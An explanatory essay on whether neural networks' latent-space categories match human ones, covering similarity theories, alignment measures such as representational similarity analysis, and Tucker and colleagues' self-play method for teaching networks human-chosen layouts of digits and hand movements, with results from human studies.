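# Whether the categories neural networks learn match human ones, and what a mismatch means for people who work with them

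## Latent spaces, human categories and how the two are compared

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, human or machine, treat the same items as similar or different. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the three fields often repeat one another's work under different names. The question arises for neural networks because they group their inputs in ways that no programmer specified, and people who work with them may wrongly assume that those groupings match human ones. Representational alignment is separate from agreement about values or goals, since a network could group animals exactly as a zoologist does and still serve a purpose that nobody wants.

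### Points, distances and clusters

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. The encoder is the part that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. Suppose the list has only two numbers, so that each photograph becomes a point on a sheet of graph paper. A mug lands at (2, 1), a wine glass at (3, 1) and a tennis ball at (2, 5). The sheet is the latent space, and each point is the representation of its photograph. The mug is 1 unit from the glass and 4 units from the ball, and these distances represent dissimilarity. With a few hundred more photographs of drinkware and balls, the points would form two clusters. Later steps in the network use only the points, so they tend to treat everything in a cluster alike, which makes the cluster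 in effect a category.

A different encoder might put the mug beside the ball, since both are about the size of a fist. The arrangement depends largely on the training. Training a classifier involves comparing its labels with the correct ones and adjusting its weights to make errors rarer. The encoder only has to arrange the points so that the network's last step can tell the labels apart. As Robbins explains in *AI's vision problem*, training on labels rewards a network for telling cats from elephants but teaches it nothing about how the two animals relate to each other or to anything else.

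An autoencoder learns without labels. Its encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, its decoder rebuilds the input from that list, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The list is usually much shorter than the input, so the encoder has to keep the information most useful for rebuilding it, and inputs with similar pixels tend to end up close together in the latent space. A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 may well be close together, for example. Training a classifier to identify digits would move them apart, but training it only to tell odd numbers from even ones wouldn't need to separate them, because both are odd.

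### How people group things

Human categories have more structure than a list of labels. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. People broadly agree on these typicality ratings, with a robin rated a very good example of a bird and a penguin a poor one. Researchers have since used such ratings to test language models. With Carolyn Mervis, Rosch found that the most typical members share the most features with the rest of the category. She also studied levels of abstraction. One object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people asked to name it mostly say "chair". Members of a category at this level, called the basic level, have many features in common and similar outlines, whereas pieces of furniture share very little. A network could therefore put the same animals in the category "bird" as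 people do but treat different ones as typical, or it could sort objects at a level that people seldom use.

Similarity also depends on who is comparing and why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) gave the example of luggage at an airport, where an onlooker notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and owner. Robbins gives a household example: a mug goes wherever it fits in a packing box, but next to the glasses in a cupboard.

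Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether similarity behaves like distance at all. A distance is the same in both directions, yet people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. A direct route is also never longer than a detour. But Jamaica is like Cuba (they are close on the map) and Cuba was like Russia (in politics), while Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. Tversky proposed describing each object by a set of features and scoring the similarity of *a* to *b* as

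S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of the two objects, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the score, and features that only one object has lower it. If α is larger than β, the distinctive features of the object named first count for more. For Tversky's participants, North Korea had fewer prominent features than China, so less is subtracted from the score when North Korea is named first. The weights can also change with the question. When one group was asked which pair was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies.

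Tversky's best-known demonstration concerns how surrounding items affect similarity judgments. Participants chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. But Norway may simply have split the vote with Sweden, without changing how similar anyone found Austria and Hungary. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, reran the experiments with larger samples and analyses fixed in advance. They found an average effect of 4.75%, and no effect when participants ranked all the options, a method that rules out vote-splitting.

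There is better evidence that context matters in cases where it changes what the comparison is about. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. An ordinary model pairs the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles. When people saw a picture of a deer as context, they left out the canoe and grouped the cart with the animals. Letting the context picture adjust the model's similarities improved its predictions of human choices by up to 15%. However, participants were asked to pick the images most like the central one, which was the context picture, so "context" here comes close to an instruction. Most networks give each input one fixed point regardless of context.

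None of this forces anyone to give up geometry. Robert Nosofsky (1986) kept the points and let the importance of each dimension vary:

d(x, y) = √( Σₖ wₖ (xₖ − yₖ)² )

Each wₖ is the weight a person gives to dimension k in a particular situation. A large weight stretches the space along that dimension, and a small one shrinks it. When size has a large weight, the mug is close to the tennis ball; when use has a large weight, it is close to the wine glass. A person therefore has no single fixed grouping for judging whether a network is right or wrong. A study can only compare the network with the grouping that the study's items and instructions brought out.

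### Getting at human representations

Engineers with access to a network can read its representations directly, but cognitive scientists have to infer people's representations from behaviour, and every method of doing so loses some information.

The simplest way to measure human similarity judgments is to ask people how similar two things are on a scale of, say, 1 to 20. But one person's 14 may be another's 9, and the question assumes that people can put a number on a similarity they feel. The odd-one-out task avoids both problems. A participant looks at three items, such as the suit, flamingo and car used as an example in *VICE* (2022), and picks the one that least belongs. The choice doesn't show why the participant made it or how close it was, and it doesn't give a similarity for each pair. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains that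 researchers have to fit a statistical model to get those similarities. The model represents each object as a point and positions the points to reproduce people's choices, so the resulting table of human similarities is partly a product of the model.

Typicality ratings show which members are central to a category, but they take the category as given. A robin and a sparrow can both score high without anyone comparing them. Performance on a joint task, where one partner uses the other's encoding to make a decision, comes closest to what matters in practice. It is also the hardest to interpret, because partners can succeed without similar representations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms, which can work in quite different ways and still return the same sorted list.

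A network's odd one out is the item that is not in the most similar of the three pairs. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, measure the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. The cosine equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For the mug, glass and ball above, it is 0.99 for mug and glass, 0.75 for mug and ball and 0.65 for glass and ball, so the ball is the odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its answer matches a person's.

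A perfect score is impossible because people disagree on triplets such as knife, table and candelabra, which have no obvious odd one out as cat, dog and candelabra does. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues, who collected the choices used in this study, gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that no set of predictions could match more than about 67% of them. Models are judged against this limit, called the noise ceiling, which reflects how much people agree with one another. Guessing gives 33%, so a network that scores 50% is about halfway from chance to the ceiling. However, the ceiling treats both careless answers and real differences between people as noise.

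### Comparing two tables

The other common method is representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008 for research on the brain. It solves an awkward problem: the units of two systems rarely correspond. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), for instance, compares networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgments. No unit in the network is "the same" as an electrode. The method therefore compares relations. For each system, researchers make a table of how similar every pair of items is, and then they correlate the two tables. Suppose that people rate the three objects from 0 to 10, and that a second encoder groups objects mainly by size:

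| Pair | People's rating | First encoder | Second encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug and wine glass | 8 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Mug and tennis ball | 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Wine glass and tennis ball | 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Because the scales differ, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order. The first encoder puts the three pairs in the same order as people do and scores 1. The second swaps the top two and scores 0.5, and a full reversal would score −1. The second encoder fails the odd-one-out task because it picks the wine glass, so the choice of measure affects how human-like it looks. Three pairs are too few for a real study. One image set that Muttenthaler and colleagues used has 118 photographs, which make 6,903 pairs.

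Two systems can hold the same information even if the correlation between their similarity tables is low. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. They score as very different in similarity analysis, but as identical when a regression predicts one system from the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) derives a related result mathematically for simplified networks without the usual nonlinear steps. Unless something constrains the representation, such networks can compute the same function and have very different similarity tables, and the correlation between the tables drifts unpredictably. A correlation with human judgments is useful, but it only compares two tables, so drawing strong conclusions about what a network can do requires a second kind of evidence.

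### What a mismatch could cost a human partner

People who work with a network want to understand its outputs, predict where it will fail, and calibrate their trust, which means being confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. All three are easier if the network's errors resemble human ones. Robbins describes vision systems that mistake a hairless Sphynx cat for an elephant, apparently because they rely on surface texture. A person would expect them to confuse the cat with another animal of the same shape, and so would watch for the wrong errors.

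Mismatches can also cause disagreements that more facts will not settle. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish divergence, a difference between two judgments, from misalignment, a difference between the representations behind them. If Galileo assigns a probability of 0.95 to the sun being the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII assigns it 0.05, they diverge by 0.90. But early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted nearly the same positions for the planets, so the two men would have seemed to agree if asked only about the date of the next eclipse. Conversely, two people can agree that vaccines come from scientific research and still disagree about making them compulsory, because one distrusts academic research.

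Suppose two people hear the same source argue that humans are warming the climate, and one thinks the source usually tells the truth while the other thinks it usually misleads. Each further argument from that source widens their disagreement, though neither is reasoning badly. Oktar and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when people take advice from machines. In earlier experiments, people readily followed an algorithm until it made a strange mistake, then quickly lost confidence in it. They may have inferred that it represented the problem differently than they did, which would be sensible in some cases and an overreaction in others. This is plausible, but the case for machines still rests mostly on analogy with research on people.

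Researchers who study human teams had a similar idea earlier. In the early 1990s, Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse described "shared mental models", the overlapping knowledge of task, equipment and teammates that lets team members anticipate one another's actions with little talk. Researchers in this tradition often ask each member to rate how closely pairs of task concepts are related, then compare the members' ratings. This is essentially the same method as representational similarity analysis.

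A mismatch is harder to notice than a wrong answer because one judgment can reveal divergence, while misalignment shows only across a range of judgments. People can use their own view of things as a starting point with a close friend, but they have little to start from with a credit-scoring algorithm. Practice also helps less than one might hope. Oktar and colleagues cite research showing that teachers are fairly accurate about which facts their pupils lack but much worse at noticing that a pupil has a different model altogether, such as a circulatory system in which the lungs play no special part.

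## Handwritten digits grouped by identity or by parity

MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is a simple case where two sensible ways of grouping the same items conflict. In *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST with a two-dimensional latent space, and the encoded images formed roughly one cluster per digit.

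A person might arrange the same images differently. Someone dialling a number could want ten clusters arranged like phone keys, while someone looking for a house on the even side of a street needs only two clusters, odd and even. Tucker and colleagues designed both layouts by hand. They did not ask people to sort digits, so calling these layouts human-intuitive is an assumption, although a mild one, since most adults can follow either. The keypad layout puts 1 next to 2 and far from 9, while the parity layout groups 1 with 9 and puts 2 in the other cluster.

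### Why encoders arrange the same digits differently

An ordinary autoencoder is trained to rebuild its inputs accurately. A variational autoencoder is also trained to keep its points, taken together, close to a standard bell-shaped cloud around the centre of the latent space. Training for accurate rebuilding keeps digits that look alike together whatever their parity, so a 4 with a nearly closed top is likely to land near the 9s.

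The bell-shaped cloud is round, so it looks the same after a quarter turn, and a decoder can learn to work just as well from the turned version. Where the 7s end up therefore depends largely on the random weights at the start of training. Labels don't set the orientation either. When Tucker and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones without giving them a layout, the networks formed clusters by parity, but at angles the researchers had not expected.

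What labels do change is how tightly each group holds together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, MNIST among them, and kept training after the networks had all but stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase the representations just before the final classification step moved into a rigid pattern, which the researchers named neural collapse. All the training images of one class shrink towards a single point, the average of that class. Measured from their common centre, the class averages become equally long and spread as far apart as geometry allows, so that the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches

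−1 / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes. The network then in effect gives each image the label of the nearest class average.

For a parity classifier, C is 2 and the cosine is −1, so the odd and even averages sit at opposite ends of a line and every 3 lies almost on top of every 7. For a digit classifier, C is 10 and the cosine is −1/9 for every pair, so a 3 is as far from an 8 as from a 1. This network groups digits into the same categories people use but captures none of the similarities people see between them. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the pattern is possible only if the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one, so a two-dimensional latent space can hold the complete pattern for parity but not for ten digits.

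Neural collapse does not erase all other information about an image. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes the collapsed arrangement as provably optimal for standard training on labels, but many of the proofs assume that training can set each representation freely, regardless of what is in the image. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested whether the image still matters by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs with little in common, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. A network trained on the five merged labels first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. These later collapsed into five, but each of the five still contained two small subclusters. An automatic clustering program recovered the original ten classes from the subclusters, and a simple classifier trained on the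 recovered labels got 93% of new photographs right, nearly matching a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The subclusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

Parity also groups images that look different, so a network trained on it may well keep faint traces of which digit it received. But those traces are tiny compared with the distance between the odd and even clusters, so a later step that relies on distance would miss them. How far collapse extends beyond the training images is also unsettled. Yang and colleagues cite one group that found it only in the training images and another that found it in new images and even new classes.

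The features that a learner picks up most easily also matter. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories based on an object's shape, size or surface pattern to 24 children aged five to seven and to an 18-layer image network. When the objects also varied in irrelevant ways and every training pair was labeled, the children got 90% right for shape and 48% for size, while the network got 60% right for shape and 100% for size. The network went through its pairs 200 times and the children saw each pair for six seconds, but a difference in the amount of training alone would not explain why the children did better on shape and the network did better on size.

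### What the images alone cannot settle

It is tempting to think that a good enough method would find the true categories in the images themselves. The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows why counting shared properties cannot do this. Suppose that two objects are similar to the extent that they belong to the same classes, and that any set of objects counts as a class. Among n objects, the number of classes that contain two particular objects is

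2^(n − 2)

whichever two they are, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. With the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, every pair shares four classes. The digits 1 and 3 share {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and the full set, and the digits 1 and 2 share {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and the full set. Being odd brings 1 and 3 no closer, because for every class that holds 1 and 3 but not 2, there is one that holds 1 and 2 but not 3. By the same count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Tversky's formula gives this result too if its features include every possible class and f simply counts them, since every pair then has equally many shared and distinctive features.

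The theorem assumes a finite set of objects and, more importantly, gives every class equal weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) instead gives more weight to classes that a shorter computer program can generate, so some pairs of objects are again more similar than others. "Odd numbers" would then count for more than an arbitrary list of digits. The theorem therefore shows that similarity depends on how features are weighted, not that all groupings are equally good or that the difference between odd and even is an illusion. For people, the weighting can come from what they need to do, and for a network it comes from the architecture, the training task and the choice of data. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the theorem as one case of a wider dependence on logic and language, along with Nelson Goodman's "grue" emeralds, which count as unchanging only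 in an unusual vocabulary where one word covers green before a certain date and blue after it.

A more recent result concerns the individual dimensions of a latent space. Many researchers hoped to train encoders in which each dimension records one meaningful factor, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, and called such representations disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this. Suppose that slant z₁ and thickness z₂ vary independently, each following the same standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures of them:

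u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that starts from u₁ and u₂, converts them back into slant and thickness, and draws the digit will produce the same images in the same proportions as a program that starts from z₁ and z₂. If the real factors are u₁ and u₂, an encoder that separates slant from thickness has mixed them, and the images contain no evidence about which pair is real. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any independent factors with a probability density.

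The proof applies to data with two or more independent factors, and to methods that see no labels and have to work for any process that could have produced the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, expects a similar result for factors that depend on each other but does not prove one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that more images would not help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited data. It also notes that real data may have structure that the theorem leaves out, and that some methods may naturally favour the right solution. The theorem is about what the axes mean, not which images are close together. The mixture of slant and thickness above only turns and flips the latent space, so it changes both axes but leaves every distance, and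 therefore every cluster, unchanged.

Experiments in the same study suggest that the difficulty is also practical. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 sets of random starting weights for each setting. The starting weights and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Most of the images showed simple shapes or single objects, so the results are weak evidence about large modern networks.

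### Two scores for a pair of agents

If neither the data nor the training task settles the layout, two networks that have to work together may need a check on whether they share one. Tucker and colleagues call each partner an agent and give it an encoder e and a classifier c, which turns the encoding of an input x into a label. Their semantic alignment score compares the encodings that agents A and B give to the same inputs:

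a_S = − (1 / Z) × average over x of (e_A(x) − e_B(x))²

Z = average over all x and x′ of (e_A(x) − e_B(x′))²

Z is the average squared distance between each of A's encodings and each of B's. Dividing by Z keeps the score from depending on the scale of the numbers. A score of 0 means the two encoders encode these inputs identically. A score of −1 means the two encodings of the same input are no closer than encodings of inputs paired at random, and lower scores are possible.

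The pragmatic alignment score measures performance on a task. One agent encodes and the other classifies, then they swap roles, and the score is the average accuracy:

a_P = ½ × [accuracy of c_A on e_B(x) + accuracy of c_B on e_A(x)]

Three encoders of the digits 1 to 4 show how the scores can diverge. Encoder A places the digits in order along a line, encoder B places them by parity, and encoder M is the mirror image of A.

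| Digit | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For A and B, the squared differences on the four digits are 0, 4, 4 and 0, and their average is 2. Over all 16 combinations of an A encoding with a B encoding, the squared differences total 56, so their average, Z, is 3.5. The semantic score is −2/3.5, or about −0.57, which is better than random pairing but far from a match.

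When both agents do the parity task, A's classifier learns that 0 and 2 mean odd and that 1 and 3 mean even. B encodes odd digits as 0 and even ones as 3, so A's classifier labels all four of B's encodings correctly. B's classifier learns two clusters. If it assigns each point to the nearer one, it labels A's 0 and 3 correctly but mistakes A's 1 (the digit 2) for odd and A's 2 (the digit 3) for even. A's classifier is therefore 100% accurate and B's is 50% accurate, which gives a pragmatic score of 0.75.

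If A received encodings only from B and the task was always parity, they would seem to work together perfectly. But if A had to identify the digit B had encoded, it would label every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. Success on a task can therefore hide a difference in representation, most easily when the task uses little of the information the encodings could carry.

Each pair of digits is as far apart in A as in its mirror image, M, so comparing their similarity tables would give a correlation of 1. Yet their semantic score is −2, and on the parity task each classifier gets all of the other's encodings wrong, for a pragmatic score of 0. Both scores test whether one agent's encodings can replace the other's, which is a stricter demand than grouping the items in the same way. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a resident of a burning building who sketches a floor plan for a firefighter.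 The sketch can have every room in the right relation to the others and still be useless if the two people disagree about which way is north.

The semantic score reveals small differences, but computing it requires the encodings as numbers, which nobody can extract from a person. The pragmatic score can be computed from the answers alone.

### Training a network to adopt a partner's layout

A new network may have to work with a partner whose layout is fixed and who is unavailable during training. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) proposed a method for the equivalent problem in games. Cars on a simulated grid can avoid crashes by all keeping left or all keeping right. An agent learns to settle on one side through self-play, which is practice with copies of itself, and a few records of what existing drivers did in particular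 situations make it more likely to choose the side they use. For digits, Tucker and colleagues replaced the reward for safe driving with accuracy on labelled images, and the driving records with images paired with the partner's encodings of them.

Their own method, Adversarially Guided Self-Play (ASP), adds unpaired examples, which are encodings from the partner without the images that produced them. A French driver in England gets this kind of evidence by noticing that everyone keeps left, without knowing what each driver saw or intended.

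1. The researchers collect a few paired examples and many unpaired ones from the partner.
2. The new encoder turns images into points. A classifier predicts the label from each point, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it.
3. For the paired images, the training program measures how far the new encoder's point lies from the partner's.
4. Another network, the adversary, receives points from both sources and estimates the probability that each one came from the partner.
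5. The program adjusts the adversary to make its estimates more accurate, and adjusts the other three networks to reduce their total loss, which includes a penalty when the adversary can tell the new encoder's points from the partner's. Steps 2 to 5 repeat many times.

The total loss has four terms:

loss = λ₁ × classification error + λ₂ × average of (x − d(e(x)))² + λ₃ × average over pairs of (z − e(x))² − λ₄ × average of log a(e(x))

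Here d is the decoder, z is the partner's encoding of a paired image, and a is the adversary's estimated probability that a point came from the partner. The λs weight the terms. The last term is small when the adversary classifies the new encoder's points as the partner's. The earlier method, Observationally Augmented Self-Play (OSP), does not have this term.

The adversary helps by ruling out encoders whose points have the wrong overall distribution. Encoder B from the example places four digits at two positions, which can be done in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The unpaired examples show that B uses each position half the time, which leaves 6 assignments. Training on parity labels removes every assignment that mixes odd and even digits at the same position, so 2 remain, one with odd digits at 0 and one with odd digits at 3. The adversary cannot distinguish between these two because both produce the same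 collection of points. A single paired example, such as the digit 1 with the encoding 0, is enough to identify the right one.

Tucker and colleagues derive a general formula for this narrowing and conclude that the adversary rules out the greatest share of encoders when many inputs share few possible encodings. This conclusion seems to result from their approximation dropping some terms, since exact counts for small cases show the opposite. With 12 inputs spread evenly over two encodings, 23% of possible encoders survive, and with six encodings only 0.3% do. But the number of survivors rises from 924 to about 7.5 million, so the paired examples must rule out far more encoders.

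The same ambiguity arises with real images. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, an earlier version of the work, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) trained a new variational autoencoder to copy the layout of another's latent space. Without paired examples, the new space had the right shape but the wrong digits in its clusters, and eight paired examples corrected this. Rotating the whole space causes the same problem as swapping digits whenever the rotated cloud of points looks like the original, and a space with more dimensions can rotate in more ways. Having too few unpaired examples can cause a separate problem. With only one, the adversary would push the encoder to send every image to the same point.

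### Results with machine partners

The 2022 study compared ASP with OSP on four tasks. Two used MNIST, and two used recordings of people's hand movements as they placed bolts in eight positions on a table.

| Task | What the classifier has to decide | Paired examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Whether a digit is odd or even | 8 |
| Digit | Which of ten digits an image shows | 32 |
| Intersection | Whether two one-second hand movements cross | 4 |
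| Target | Which of eight positions a hand is moving towards | 16 |

For each task, Tucker and colleagues trained ten partner networks with two-dimensional latent spaces and no guidance about layout. They then used each method to train a new network for every partner. On all four tasks, the networks trained with ASP produced encodings significantly closer to their partners' and reached significantly higher accuracy when exchanging encodings with them. The advantage was smaller in accuracy than in distance, as one would expect, because a misplaced point is still classified correctly if it stays on the correct side of a boundary.

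The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the pragmatic score is a good proxy for the semantic one. The evidence is encouraging but limited. The same training method does best on both scores in four tasks, but this does not rule out pairs like A and B, where one direction of the exchange works perfectly despite a clear mismatch.

Further tests on MNIST varied the number of dimensions and paired examples, and measured error in the rebuilt image, which is a finer measure than the label. With 32 paired examples, ASP had lower errors than OSP in latent spaces of 8 to 64 dimensions. The researchers had expected its advantage to shrink steadily as the space grew. Instead, ASP's results first improved, because more dimensions can carry more detail about an image, and then got worse, which they attribute to rotations that the paired examples could no longer determine. With 32 dimensions,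 ASP helped most when there were enough paired examples to determine the orientation of the space but too few to determine its whole layout. In the 2020 version of this test, 16 pairs were enough for the rebuilt image to show more than the right digit, and with 32 pairs it was nearly as good as when one autoencoder did both the encoding and the decoding. Across that paper's experiments, which also included a navigation task and a lever-pulling game, Tucker and colleagues found that for some number of pairs ASP did as well as other methods with twice as many.

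These comparisons equalize the number of paired examples but not the total information. ASP also received a large set of unpaired encodings (2,048 in the 2020 digit tests), which OSP does not use. When the partner is a network, a program can easily generate as many of these encodings as needed. A human partner cannot supply them in this form, so for the tests with human participants, the researchers generated both the paired and unpaired examples from layouts they had designed themselves.

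## People paired with classifiers trained on chosen groupings

Tucker and colleagues also trained networks to follow their hand-designed layouts and tested whether people outside the project could work with them. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay, and most of them probably knew little about machine learning. The researchers trained more than 200 networks, ten for each combination of task, layout and training method, and wrote ten-question surveys based on them. Every survey included a question that anyone who had read the instructions should get right, and the researchers discarded responses from people who got it wrong.

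The four tasks were the same as in the tests with machine partners: parity, digit, intersection and target. The layouts for the first two were the keypad and the odd and even clusters. The researchers designed two more layouts for the hand movements. One turns a one-second movement into a point on a plane, where the points for each of the eight bolt positions form a ray. The other turns the movement into a 16-by-16-pixel sketch of the hand's path seen from above.

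Each survey began with a plain description of the machine and some worked examples, each showing an input, the network's encoding of it and the resulting label. Participants then did one of two tasks, which match the two halves of the pragmatic alignment score. In the choosing surveys, they saw an input and picked the encoding most likely to make the machine label it correctly. The options were the network's own encoding of that input and others that led to different labels. There were five options for digits and targets and two for parity and intersection, so guessing would succeed 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. In the reading surveys, participants saw only an encoding and had to name the label. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time for digits, 12.5% for targets and 50% for parity and intersection.

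### The baselines

Two kinds of network had no layout to copy. One, called the unguided network below, was an ordinary autoencoder with a classifier attached. The other was a prototype network. Li, Liu and colleagues developed this design in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) so that people could follow the network's reasoning.

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with typical cases. It learns a set of prototypes, which are points in its latent space, and measures the squared distance from each new encoding to every prototype. A final step weights these distances and converts them into a probability for each label. In the simplest version, with one prototype per label and equal weights, the probability of label k for an encoding z is

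exp(−‖z − pₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − pⱼ‖²)

where pₖ is the prototype for label k. Suppose that the only labels are 4 and 9, with prototypes at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and that an image lands at (1.5, 1). The squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, and the network gives the label 4 a probability of about 88%.

As in the networks described earlier, training rewards accurate labels and accurate rebuilding of the image, but it also adds two terms. The first pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, so that the decoder can turn the prototype into a recognisable picture. The second pulls every training image towards at least one prototype, which gathers the images into clusters. A user can then see that the network labeled an image 4 because it is closer to a picture of a typical 4 than to one of a typical 9. Li and colleagues argue that this explanation is faithful because the network computes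 its answer from those distances, whereas an explanation that a separate program produces afterwards may not reflect the computation. On new MNIST images, the network was 99.22% accurate, compared with 99.23% for a similar ordinary network.

This training does nothing to put the 4s where a person would expect to find them, and the clusters in Tucker and colleagues' prototype networks were arranged unintuitively. The network is a useful baseline because it has clusters but no familiar layout. The comparison may still be a little unfair to it. A drafting note left in one published copy of the study mentions another condition, "PCN Decoded", whose results the researchers had cut from the trust test to save space. The name suggests that participants saw the prototypes as pictures, which was the purpose of the original design. According to the note, including those results would have strengthened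 the researchers' case.

### Digits and parity

The figures below are the percentages of correct answers. ASP and OSP are the training methods with and without the adversary.

| Network | Parity, choosing | Parity, reading | Digit, choosing | Digit, reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Keypad layout, ASP | 56 | 63 | 68 | 52 |
| Parity layout, ASP | 61 | 82 | 34 | 30 |
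| Keypad layout, OSP | – | – | 26 | 33 |
| Parity layout, OSP | 62 | 70 | – | – |
| Unguided network | 69 | 75 | 33 | 24 |
| Prototype network | 65 | 82 | 53 | 30 |

People did far better on the digit task with the keypad layout than with the parity layout, scoring 68% against 34% when choosing and 52% against 30% when reading. The scores with the parity layout are close to what people would get from knowing parity alone. A participant who could tell only whether an encoding was odd or even would read the right digit 20% of the time. When choosing, fewer than two of the four wrong options share the right digit's parity on average, so guessing among the options with the right parity would succeed about 40% of the time. The network could still separate the digits inside each parity cluster, but people seem to have missed most of that detail.

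Results on the parity task were more mixed. The parity layout beat the keypad layout, clearly when people read and slightly when they chose, but it did no better overall than networks trained without a layout. Compared with the parity layout, the unguided network scored 8 points higher when people chose and 7 points lower when they read. Each figure is based on only 110 to 150 answers, so gaps of that size could easily be chance. Averaged over the two jobs, the parity layout and the unguided network both have a pragmatic score of about 0.72, and the prototype network scored slightly higher, at 0.735. The layout's lack of advantage makes sense because any network trained on parity labels forms two clusters, and a few worked examples are enough to show which is which. The digit task has ten clusters, so people have much more to learn and a familiar arrangement saves them more work. The digit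 averages are 0.60 for the keypad layout, 0.42 for the prototype network and 0.29 for the unguided one.

A good layout was not enough by itself, though. People scored only 26% and 33% with OSP networks, even though these learned the keypad from the same paired examples as ASP networks. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to the sharper boundaries that ASP produces between clusters. If so, part of the ASP keypad's advantage may come from those boundaries and not from its resemblance to a phone. The prototype network is some evidence that arrangement matters too, since its training also tightens clusters and people still did worse with it. The study didn't include a cleaner test, which would use ASP to train networks on a scrambled keypad, with equally sharp clusters in an arbitrary order.

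### Sketches and points

For the hand movements, the better layout depended on which job the person had.

| Network | Intersection, choosing | Intersection, reading | Target, choosing | Target, reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Points, ASP | 58 | 68 | 20 | 53 |
| Sketches, ASP | 79 | 61 | 63 | 36 |
| Points, OSP | 59 | 62 | 30 | 11 |
| Sketches, OSP | 70 | 53 | 44 | 33 |
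| Unguided network | 65 | 56 | 31 | 34 |
| Prototype network | 56 | 55 | 27 | 5 |

When people chose an encoding for the target task, they got 63% right with sketches and 20% with points, which is the guessing rate. When they read the machine's encoding, they got 36% right with sketches and 53% with points. The result surprised Tucker and colleagues, who had expected points to be enough for a task with only eight possible answers.

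They suggest that people do better when they have less of the work to do themselves. Matching a movement to a sketch only requires comparing two shapes, while matching it to a point requires working out where the hand is going and then finding the ray for that position. Points are easier to read, however, because a point on the ray for position 3 already gives the answer, while a sketch of one second of movement leaves the person to guess where the hand would have gone next. That guess is hard because people placed the bolts in any order they liked and some of the one-second clips reveal little about the destination.

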